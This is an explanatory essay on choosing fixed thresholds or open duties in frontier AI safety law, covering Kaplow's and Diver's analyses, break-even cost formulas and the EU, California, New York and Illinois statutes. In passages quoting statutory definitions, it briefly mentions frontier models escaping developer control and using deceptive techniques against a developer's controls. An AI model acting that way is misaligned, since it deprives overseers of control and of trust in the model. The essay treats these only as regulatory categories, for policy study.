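# Rules versus standards in AI safety law: fixed thresholds and duties to do what is reasonably practicable

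## Rules, standards and the AI obligations they describe

A legal command can take the form of a rule or a standard. A rule, such as "drive no faster than 70 mph", fixes what the law requires before anyone acts. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", names a quality or an aim, and people must work out what it requires in each case. Most bodies of safety law use both, and legislators writing AI law must choose between them for each obligation.

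The obligations discussed here concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Legislators worry that such a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack unsupervised, or escape its developer's control. A law can set a fixed threshold, a stated value above which an obligation, a limit or a ban applies. In AI law, this is usually the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A law can also impose an open duty, such as the duty in British workplace law to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Choosing between them is difficult because AI changes within months and nobody measures it well. A threshold may quickly become outdated, and an open duty may have no settled practice to give it meaning.

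### From the speed limit to the reasonable driver

A driver under a 70 mph limit can tell from the speedometer whether she is complying, and a court that has the radar reading needs little else. A driver under a duty to keep to a reasonable speed has to guess how a court will later weigh the rain, the traffic and her tyres. The legislature sets the limit when it enacts the law, but with the duty it leaves a court to decide at the hearing what speed was reasonable for her.

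Louis Kaplow, a professor at Harvard Law School, built the usual economic analysis of the choice between rules and standards on that difference in timing. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) defines a law as a rule to the extent that its content is set ex ante, before the regulated act, and as a standard to the extent that its content is set ex post, after the act. In his pollution example, a rule might list the specific hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide after a spill whether the substance was hazardous.

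Many laws fall between rules and standards, for example by giving a partial list of what counts as hazardous or a set of criteria for deciding. A law's position also depends on more than its wording. Kaplow treats an openly worded law as essentially a rule if everybody knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of how dangerous each substance is, because a polluter can look up the answer beforehand. The same statutory phrase can therefore become more like a rule without amendment, as case law and guidance accumulate. For example, "appropriate precautions" is a much more definite requirement in an industry with decades of published practice than in one with two or three years of it.

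Writers on AI often use other names for the two ends of the spectrum. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast high-level principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") with specific rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities by a stated protocol. They too describe a spectrum, and they add that the right point on it can differ between requirements and change over time. But their spectrum is one of specificity, which Kaplow treats as separate from timing.

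### When the content arrives, and how much of it there is

Kaplow asks when somebody fixes a law's content and how finely that content distinguishes one kind of behaviour from another. He calls the second property precision. An environmental regulation is more precise if it distinguishes between more pollutants, and a negligence regime is more precise if it tailors the level of care to different people in different settings.

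Rules and standards can each be simple or complex. A flat 70 mph speed limit is a simple rule. A schedule of limits by vehicle weight, road type, visibility and hour of the day is a complex rule, but it is just as fixed in advance. "Drive at a reasonable speed" becomes a complex standard if the court hears experts on braking distances, and a very simple one if a busy magistrate considers only whether it was raining.

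Contrary to a common assumption, rules can draw finer distinctions than standards do in practice. Tax codes and many safety regulations are rules, and they draw far more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what tax or safety regime was appropriate. A judge applying a standard may consider everything, but Kaplow argues that doing so would take nearly unlimited time and money. In an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, the parties do not commission many expert studies.

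The most common complaint against rules is that they are over-inclusive (they catch cases that the law's purpose does not reach) and under-inclusive (they miss cases that it does). Suppose that 80 mph is safe on a dry, empty motorway and that anything above 40 is dangerous in fog. A flat limit of 70 punishes a harmless driver doing 75 in the dry and clears a dangerous one doing 65 in fog, because it treats both conditions alike. Separate limits of 80 for dry roads and 40 for fog would remove both errors, and the law would still be a rule. A court that applied a standard of "reasonable speed" without considering fog would make similar mistakes. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) therefore treats the detail of a law separately from its timing. A fair comparison is between a rule and a standard that courts apply with the same amount of detail, since otherwise the standard gets credit for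 accuracy that comes from detail.

Some of the error would remain even in a more detailed rule, because its author can only separate the cases she can foresee, whereas a court looking back at an accident already knows which facts mattered. This remaining error is small for speed limits, because roads and fog stay much the same, but it is probably large for AI. A drafter in 2023, however careful, could not have written a good clause for a danger that nobody noticed until 2026.

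Attempts to define a frontier model show legislators adding detail for these reasons. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the definitions through several drafts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 provisionally covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Like the fog limit, the second threshold added a category and was fixed just as early as the first.

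Two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed opposite problems with a fixed computing threshold. The May 2024 version covered models that either exceeded 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. The second test added a standard ("reasonably be expected") to the rule to guard against under-inclusiveness, since better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing. The final version dropped that test and required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, which guarded against over-inclusiveness as computing gets cheaper.

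### What a threshold measures, and what it is for

AI law and policy use three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single multiplication or addition. A capability threshold is based on what the finished model can do in tests, such as whether it gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. A risk threshold is based on the probability and severity of harm. To give an example with made-up figures, a legislature might forbid any model that carries more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident killing a thousand people.

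Safety laws are meant to reduce risk, but compute is easier to measure than either risk or capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and others can check it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and the Institute for Law & AI's paper warns that a definition built on nested proxies can easily stop serving its purpose.

A threshold can set a legal limit or determine who has certain duties. A speed limit is a crude limit on risk, and anyone who exceeds it breaks the law. The weight above which a lorry must carry a tachograph is a scope threshold, so the owner of a heavier lorry has extra duties but has done nothing wrong. Any of the three quantities could serve either purpose. A legislature could ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or it could require developers to start filing reports at the same figure. Those two laws would have almost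 nothing in common, so a reader can learn little from a compute figure in a statute without checking what the statute bans or requires at that point.

A duty to do what is reasonably practicable obliges whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than the risk it removes, rather than to meet a fixed threshold. Let C be the cost of the next measure, B the value of the harm it would avert, and D a disproportion factor greater than one. The duty-holder may stop only when C is greater than D × B. If D were 3, a safeguard that costs £2 million and averts £1 million of expected harm would be compulsory, although an ordinary cost-benefit test, where D is 1, would reject it. At £4 million the same safeguard would no longer be compulsory. The duty does not set D, so somebody has to judge in each case what counts as gross disproportion. Engineers and regulators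 call the level of risk that remains at the stopping point ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The duty is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and it becomes more demanding without amendment whenever a good safeguard becomes cheaper.

### The AI statutes as of December 2026

Four enacted statutes deal with extreme risks from frontier models. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026, becoming the third state with comprehensive duties of this kind by the count in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Some of its duties start in January 2027 and its audits a year later, so in December 2026 only the European and Californian duties bind. Connecticut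 has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, as Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, and Congress has passed none of the federal proposals.

The table sorts the main obligations by form. The three state laws share most of their text, so they share rows.

| Law | Part | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Who is covered (Art. 51) | General-purpose models with "high impact capabilities"; a presumption applies above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission may designate others | Standard with a rule inside it |
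| EU AI Act | Safety duties (Art. 55) | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep cybersecurity adequate | Standard |
| EU AI Act | Incidents (Art. 55) | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Standard |
| California, New York, Illinois | Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; the heavier duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue | Rule |
| California, New York, Illinois | Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one's own framework for catastrophic risk | Rule to have one; the developer supplies the content |
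| California, New York, Illinois | Incidents | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois); within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Rule for the deadline, partly a standard for the trigger |
| Illinois | Audit | Yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 | Rule to have one; the test is largely the developer's own framework |

The states' scope provisions are almost pure rules. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. New York State Senate's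 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two figures. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing scope, definitions and core obligations.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The review must consider the qualities the drafters evidently wanted in a rule: whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

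The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and works differently because it is combined with official discretion. Crossing it is enough for a model to be covered, but the Commission can also include a model below it if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for that judgement, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission may also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

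Once a threshold has brought a provider under the law, few of the provider's duties are defined by numbers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how much mitigation is enough. It also lacks a test for when the provider may stop, which the duty to do what is reasonably practicable has. A code of practice and, later, technical standards are meant to supply some of the missing detail.

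The American laws instead have developers write their own safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The statute sets no capability threshold or minimum mitigation of its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks across enacted and proposed laws.

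The Californian regime does not quite fit Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. Once a developer has published a framework, the state can penalise it for breaking the framework's terms. A precise commitment, such as not releasing a model that passes a specified test until a specified safeguard is in place, therefore works much like a rule, because its content is set before the developer acts and the developer knows what it is. But the regulated firm wrote the commitment and can rewrite it, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards leaves a rather weak standard in place. How rule-like the regime is therefore depends on how each company drafts its framework.

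The state laws come closest to a risk threshold in their definition of catastrophic risk. In California and New York, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material". Presumably a one-in-fifty chance would meet that description and a one-in-a-billion chance would not, but the wide range between them is left unclear. The definition determines which risks the framework,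 the reports and the incident rules must address, but does not itself prohibit anything.

The numbers that directly bind conduct are the reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the Illinois periods as 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent. These deadlines are rules, but the events that trigger them are less precisely defined. In California and New York, one kind of critical incident is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Two competent engineers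 could easily disagree about whether a given incident demonstrates such a risk.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the EU's duty to report AI incidents depends on a single uncertain definition. It suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository. This explanation is speculative, and OpenAI may have had other reasons. Still, when it is unclear what triggers a reporting duty, a company has room to decide that the duty does not apply.

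Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require them, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the requirement as a shift from relying on documents that developers write to verifying them. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor tests compliance with the developer's own framework. An audit of that kind can catch a company that breaks its commitments, but it is much less effective when the company has committed to little.

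The penalties differ far more than the duties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Carahsoft gives the same figures for Illinois. In California and New York these penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under those provisions if it fails to. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum per violation. All of these provisions combine a rule with a standard by fixing a maximum penalty and leaving the amount below it to judgement.

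The laws use numbers to set who is covered, when a report is due and how large a fine can get, but not how safe a model has to be. The European Act leaves that to an open duty, and the American acts leave it mostly to the developer. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which the state requires disclosure but does not judge which products are good.

The penalty clause of SB 53 applies to a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. It does not list releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. That omission makes it hard to accept the reading in which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* holds that the catastrophic-risk standard creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. The statute's opening findings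 mention developers "taking due care", but findings impose no duty.

New York came close to having such a duty. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred the deployment of any frontier model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows. This limit on risk was written as a pure standard, but it never took effect. Governor Hochul approved the bill on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and removed the prohibition. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment brought New York into line with California.

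An open standard still applies outside these statutes. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide that their duties add to those under other law. A developer that fully follows its own framework can therefore still be sued for negligence, and a court would then ask, after the harm, whether its precautions had been reasonable.

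## What each form costs to write, follow and enforce

Under a rule, the legislature or an agency works out most of what a safety law requires just once, when it writes the text. Under a standard, each developer has to work out some of this before each decision, and a court or regulator does so again whenever someone disputes a decision. Economists therefore compare the two forms largely by how many times people would have to repeat this work.

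In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Ehrlich and Posner explained the choice between precise and general laws as largely an effort to keep costs down. Kaplow later built a fuller model, and he credits them and Colin Diver, then a law professor at Boston University, with several of its points about legal costs and behaviour. Diver also asked what makes a legal text good, and his answer helps explain the cost comparison.

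### A retirement age for pilots

Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), judges a legal text by three properties. A text is transparent if everyone it addresses understands its words the same way. It is accessible if they can apply it to a real case without much trouble or expense. It is congruent if following it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted, so an over-inclusive or under-inclusive rule has poor congruence.

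Diver's example is a 1959 American regulation that barred anyone from flying an airliner after turning 60. He supposes the policymaker wants a pilot to retire once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The policymaker could write that aim into law in at least three ways, and each has a counterpart in AI.

| Pilot rule | AI counterpart | Transparent? | Accessible? | Congruent? |
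|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after turning 60 | Nobody may release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Nobody may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Less than it seems | Only if courts share the policymaker's view of "unreasonable" |
| Tables disqualify certain combinations of age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on | Tables disqualify certain combinations of test scores, safeguards and types of access | Yes | No | Potentially well |

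The age limit grounds many pilots who could fly safely and may let a few unsafe ones keep flying. A compute limit has the same defect. The tables might separate safe cases from unsafe ones quite well, but a pilot or a developer would need an expert to work through them.

The "unreasonable risk" version of the pilot rule is harder to assess. For AI, it is close to the prohibition that New York dropped. Diver points out that the single judgement this short rule seems to call for may rest on as many separate enquiries as the tables spell out. The phrase would also be as transparent as the age limit if all pilots happened to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60".

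Diver tries to fix these versions, but each fix creates a new problem. An exception for fit pilots over 60 has to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is opaque, while a test of lifting weights and running five miles has little to do with flying. Adding a list of factors to the open version, such as age, alertness and experience, gives pilots little guidance unless they also know how much each factor counts. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act is a list of this kind. A provider whose model falls just below 10^25 FLOP can read all the criteria and still not know whether the Commission will designate the model.

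Diver also describes an experiment for measuring the three properties. A regulator would ask a random sample of the people the law addresses to apply its text to hypothetical cases. How often they agreed with one another would measure transparency, how often they agreed with the lawmaker would measure congruence, and how long they took would measure accessibility. Diver considered these measures expensive and only approximate. Frontier AI law addresses so few people that the cost should be modest. California could have thirty safety engineers spend a day classifying invented incidents under its phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", and use the spread of their answers to estimate how much guidance to issue.

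Diver judges the precision of a rule by its social costs and benefits. His ideal lawmaker estimates these for each possible wording, picks the one with the largest net benefit, and stops adding rules when the next one's costs would exceed its benefits. Lawyers often treat precision as good in itself. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, took a general position in favour of precise rules and recommended them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Parole Commission and others. Diver's article grew partly out of a report to the Conference.

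### Paying once or paying every time

Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to create, because the drafter has to investigate the hazard and settle the details in advance, even for cases that may never arise. Standards usually cost more to follow and enforce, because a firm has to predict what a tribunal will decide, and the tribunal has to investigate whatever the drafter left open.

The number of decisions that a law governs therefore matters most. Millions of drivers pass the same speed-limit signs, so it makes sense for lawmakers to study braking distances once rather than leave each driver to do it. If a law covers something that happens once a decade, long drafting is hardly worth the effort, since a court can study the case if it arises.

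A simplified version of the comparison gives a break-even number of decisions. It needs these quantities:

- F_R and F_S are the costs of drafting the rule and the standard.
- a_R and a_S are what a firm spends on advice for each decision under the rule and under the standard.
- p is the chance that a decision goes to a tribunal.
- e_R and e_S are the costs of the proceedings if it does.
- m is the extra harm per decision that results from the rule's poorer fit.

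Over n decisions the rule costs F_R + n(a_R + p × e_R + m) in total, and the standard costs F_S + n(a_S + p × e_S). Setting the two totals equal and solving for n gives:

n* = (F_R − F_S) / [(a_S − a_R) + p(e_S − e_R) − m]

The numerator is the extra cost of drafting a rule, and the denominator is the amount the rule saves on each decision. If the denominator is positive, the rule costs less overall once the law governs more than n* decisions. If it is zero or negative, a rule that costs more to draft never recovers that extra cost.

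In an invented example, a law on releasing frontier models costs $18 million more to draft as a rule than as a standard. Under the standard, a developer spends $1 million more on advice for each major decision, one decision in ten leads to proceedings, and those proceedings cost $5 million more than they would under the rule. If the rule fits as well as the standard, it saves $1 million + 0.1 × $5 million = $1.5 million per decision and breaks even after 12 decisions. If its poorer fit causes $1 million of extra harm per decision, the saving falls to $0.5 million and the rule breaks even after 36 decisions.

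AI rules may go out of date quickly, so the time needed to reach that number also matters. If developers together make 20 major decisions a year, the rule has to last about 7 months in the first case and 1.8 years in the second. The table shows the same invented example with three more values of m.

| Extra harm per decision (m) | Saving per decision | Break-even number | Time at 20 decisions a year |
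|---|---|---|---|
| −$1 million | $2.5 million | 7.2 | About 4 months |
| $0 | $1.5 million | 12 | About 7 months |
| $1 million | $0.5 million | 36 | 1.8 years |
| $1.4 million | $0.1 million | 180 | 9 years |
| $1.5 million | $0 | None | Never |

A mistake of half a million dollars in estimating m can thus determine whether a rule pays for itself within two years or never does. If an agency had to rewrite the rule every year at the full $18 million, the rule would be worth having only if m stayed below $0.6 million.

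### Firms that never find out what the law requires

The table includes a negative value of m because a standard can produce worse behaviour than a badly fitting rule if firms do not know what the standard requires. In Kaplow's model, people pay to learn the law only when the answer is worth more to them than the advice costs. People who gain little from an activity may give it up, and people who gain a great deal may go ahead whatever the sanction. Those in between have the most reason to find out what the law requires.

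Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) describes three cases in its summary of Kaplow's model. If nobody consults the law before acting, the legislature need only compare the cost of drafting a rule with the cost of each court case multiplied by the expected number of accidents. If everybody takes legal advice under either form, the legislature must also count the cost of that advice. If people would look up a rule in a statute book but wouldn't pay a lawyer to study case law and predict how a court would apply a standard, the rule improves their precautions as well as saving on hearings.

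In the invented example, if the rule's poor fit causes $1 million of harm per decision and firms' misunderstanding of the standard causes $2 million, then m is −$1 million and the rule pays for itself by the eighth decision.

For the same reason, detailed rules are less burdensome than they look. Kaplow describes a complex scheme of permitted routes for hazardous cargo. Most drivers ignore it because they rarely or never carry such cargo, while hauliers who carry it regularly learn it. A long technical rule for half a dozen AI developers would cost other software companies very little, provided they could easily tell that it did not cover them. Even if the developers it did cover spent heavily on compliance, that would not prove the rule too complex, since they might be spending the money on distinctions that affect safety.

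Large AI developers can afford legal advice on what a duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks means, but lawyers can give only a rough answer while there are hardly any decided cases. A developer may therefore spend heavily on advice and still misjudge the duty, which makes the standard both more expensive to follow and less effective. A start-up that trains one large model is closer to Kaplow's uninformed actor, because it may never seek legal advice.

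### Few developers, unlike decisions and large stakes

Some features of frontier AI favour standards. Few firms train these models, so a law about them governs few decisions, and those decisions differ. Releasing a chatbot to the public, giving a government agency a model with strong hacking skills, and letting a model run experiments inside the company create different dangers, and a clause written for one may suit the others badly. Suppose the 20 yearly decisions fell into five equally common kinds, each needing its own clause at the full $18 million. Each clause would govern only four decisions a year and, with m at zero, would take three years to break even instead of 7 months.

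Rules have an advantage when the same questions recur. A developer that releases several versions of a model a year faces some of the same questions each time, such as whether it must finish its tests before release and when it must send the results to the regulator. An agency can answer those questions once, in a rule. The number of decisions a rule governs therefore depends on how often the question comes up as well as on the number of firms, and a requirement that applies to every release may reach n* quickly even in an industry of five companies.

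Large stakes also seem to favour rules. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a launch will spend heavily on advice about a vague duty, and will fight hard if a regulator challenges the launch. Kaplow notes that litigants often spend more than the extra accuracy is worth to society, because each considers its own gain from winning. A clear rule would leave them less to argue about, which would save more money in a large dispute than in a small one.

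But large stakes also affect m, and can make it outweigh everything else in the formula. If a badly fitting rule adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per decision of an accident that costs $100 billion, it adds $10 million of expected harm per decision, nearly seven times what the rule saves on advice and hearings. If the rule instead fits well and removes the same risk, because developers would have misread the standard, then m is −$10 million and the rule pays for itself by the second decision.

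For catastrophic risks, then, the cost of lawyers and drafters may hardly matter, and the better form is the one that leads to fewer dangerous mistakes. The frequency argument is most useful when the harm from a mistake is about as large as the cost of the advice that would have prevented it, as with parking restrictions. It probably applies better to the paperwork an AI statute requires than to the decision whether a model is safe to release.

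### When only the firm knows what safety costs

A lawmaker often does not know what a safeguard would cost the firms that must install it. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, keep Kaplow's timing but drop his assumption that these costs are public. In their example of bank capital, each bank knows what a larger reserve would cost it, while the regulator has only an estimate of how costs vary across banks.

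Under a rule, the regulator sets banks' required level of care at the start. Under a standard, it tells banks to take due care, watches what they do, and then sets a level that all of them must meet. This is closer to an AI regulator reviewing developers' safety measures than to a court hearing a claim after an accident.

If a regulator waits to set a requirement and many firms adopt a safeguard in anticipation, it can infer that the safeguard is fairly cheap and require it of everyone. But the firms have to act before they know the requirement, so some do more than they need to and waste money, while others do too little and pay to retrofit. Firms can avoid both mistakes when a rule sets the requirement in advance.

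A large firm can also manipulate the regulator. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard brings the public $10 million of benefit and costs a developer either $4 million or $16 million, and that only the developer knows which. The regulator wants the safeguard only if it costs $4 million. If the regulator has to decide in advance, it should require the safeguard when the probability of the lower cost exceeds (16 − 10) / (16 − 4), or one half. At a probability of 80%, the requirement has an expected net benefit of 0.8 × $6 million − 0.2 × $6 million = $3.6 million.

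Now suppose the regulator uses a standard, there is only one developer, and retrofitting adds $7 million to the cost. Installing the safeguard later would cost a low-cost developer $11 million for a benefit of $10 million, so a regulator that only compared costs with benefits would not require it. The developer can foresee this, so it never installs the safeguard, and the public loses the $3.6 million that the rule would have brought on average. In Kotowski and colleagues' analysis, such a regulator does better to impose a rule before the developer acts.

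The gross disproportion test in a reasonably practicable duty changes the result. If the disproportion factor D is 1.5, the developer may refuse the safeguard only if it costs more than $15 million. The $11 million retrofit stays compulsory, so the low-cost developer gains nothing by waiting, while the high-cost developer may refuse at $16 million. A larger D would also keep the threat credible, but at D = 3 the high-cost developer would also have to install a safeguard that costs more than its benefits are worth. The regulator can choose a good value of D only if it already has some idea of the costs it is trying to discover.

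Manipulation is much harder in an industry of many small firms, because no single firm's conduct changes what the regulator infers about the rest. Frontier AI is closer to the case of one large bank. It has only a handful of developers, so each one's practice is a large part of the evidence about which safeguards are practicable. A developer that holds back from adopting an expensive safeguard makes it look less practicable for its rivals too.

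Kotowski and colleagues find that standards become more attractive when the regulator is very uncertain about costs, as it must be with AI safeguards that hardly anyone has used. They also find that a regulator can often learn something valuable from firms that behave strategically. Whether it should wait to learn depends largely on how hard it is to adjust later. A developer can add a filter to a hosted model fairly quickly, but it may have to retrain the model to remove a dangerous skill, and it cannot recall weights that it has published. Waiting to see what developers do is therefore much riskier with decisions about publishing weights than with decisions about filters.

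### Costs and biases outside the formula

In both models, a rule-maker who gathers information gets honest information. *General and Specific Legal Rules* (Mahoney and Sanchirico, 2004) drops that assumption, because legislatures and agencies learn about an industry largely from the industry itself. The paper compares a separate rule for each activity with one general rule for all of them. To illustrate the difference, it retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's story of a Vermont justice who heard a claim over a broken butter churn, found nothing about churns in the statutes, and gave judgment for the defendant.

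In one model, each person runs one risky activity and pays the full cost of taking care in it, while everyone shares the benefit equally. With 100 people, a unit of care that costs 0.5 and is worth 1 gives society a net gain of 0.5. The person who pays for it gets only 0.01 of the benefit, so they lobby for less care. If the lawmaker writes a separate rule for each activity, nobody else finds that rule worth lobbying over, and the lawmaker, who takes statements at face value, sets the level of care too low.

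A single rule for all activities removes this bias, because each lobbyist must weigh the burden on himself against the benefit of restraining everyone else. But the rule may fit any particular activity badly. Whether it does better overall depends on the activities' average social cost and how much that cost varies.

A frontier AI statute is a specific law in Mahoney and Sanchirico's sense, since it covers a few companies that know far more about their models than legislators do. Those companies would have less influence over the wording of a general safety duty that also covered chemical plants and railways. Mahoney and Sanchirico do not compare rules with standards, and a law written only for AI can contain an open duty. Still, a useful numerical threshold nearly always has to be specific to one industry, so thresholds are more exposed to this kind of lobbying. The bias is probably smaller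 in practice than in Mahoney and Sanchirico's model, because legislators also hear from academics, rival firms and campaigners who think AI rules are worth lobbying over.

The people who choose the form of a law do not pay all of its costs. In the invented example with m at zero, a standard that governs 60 decisions saves the legislature $18 million in drafting but costs firms and tribunals an extra $90 million. A legislature with few technical staff might still choose the standard. Diver says the two most likely causes of badly drafted regulations are poor information and this kind of gap between private and social preferences.

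The formula also holds the cost of legal advice constant, although each court ruling can make later advice cheaper. It leaves out how a firm may change its behaviour near a fixed threshold or under an uncertain duty.

Eric Posner's more basic objection is that a legislature cannot choose between rules and standards by calculation because it does not have the numbers. It would need the cost of legal advice, the chance of an accident when people know the law and when they do not, the expected harm, and more. If it could get all of these from hearings and studies, it would also learn what the law should require, and might as well write a rule. If it could get only some, it would first have to decide whether the hearings were worth holding, and before that how to make that decision, and so on without end.

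He adds that real legislatures mostly copy earlier laws. The AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois share most of their text, so they fit that description better than they fit Kaplow's model.

Posner accepts that economic models can still direct attention to the right variables. An official can estimate most of the variables here by counting developers and releases, asking law firms what they charge, and working out what it would cost to write a rule. Posner's objection is strongest against m, because anybody who could say how much harm a compute threshold causes by catching the wrong models would know enough to write a better threshold. But m is probably small for a reporting deadline, and an official could make a decent case for "72 hours" over "without undue delay" from the cost of advice alone.

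## The case for fixed thresholds

Comparing drafting and legal costs does little to decide between rules and standards when a single mistake could kill thousands of people. Supporters of fixed thresholds therefore rely more on how a number set in advance affects the people who decide whether to train, release or block a model.

A developer that spends months and hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know beforehand what the law will require of the finished model. If the law specifies the filter required for a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the developer can build it during training and avoid a costly retrofit. Representative Jay Obernolte made a similar appeal in July 2026 when he introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and promised developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte,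 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

A fixed threshold also treats rivals alike. If a safeguard delays a launch by six weeks, a developer that reads an open duty strictly loses six weeks to a competitor that reads it loosely. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it noted that several companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily and that the law would now require them for all covered models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a much more demanding rule. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days on its own, which may be shorter because a company that waits alone loses time to its competitors.

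Outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement. Two honest auditors with the training logs should agree on whether a run passed 10^26 operations, but they can easily disagree about whether mitigation was "adequate". This advantage shrinks as the threshold measures something closer to the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a regulator checking a developer's risk estimate has to examine the reasoning case by case and may have to produce its own estimate.

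### Following a rule where it fits badly

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why anyone would obey a rule in a case where it doesn't serve its purpose. His examples include a restaurant that bans dogs because they tend to annoy the diners. The ban is over-inclusive, since some dogs are quiet. But a waiter who admits every quiet dog is applying the ban's purpose and using the ban itself as, at most, a rule of thumb. In Schauer's account, the restaurant has a rule only if the staff treat the fact that an animal is a dog as a reason to keep it out, even when that dog would bother nobody, so anyone who wants a rule has to accept some bad results.

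Schauer concedes that an ideal decision-maker would do better without rules. He defends rules because real decision-makers may be biased, hurried or badly informed, and may make more mistakes using their own judgment than they would by following a rule. Rules transfer the decision from them to the rule-makers. He also accepts that a rule may be set aside when the reasons against following it are unusually strong.

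Suppose that 100 models cross a capability threshold that bars their release, but ten of them are in fact safe. Suppose also that executives, if allowed to release any model they judged safe, would release nine of the safe models and five of the 90 dangerous ones. The strict rule would then cause nine needless delays that discretion would avoid, but prevent five dangerous releases. It is therefore better if a dangerous release does more than 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 times as much harm as a needless delay. For a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, the ratio is surely far higher.

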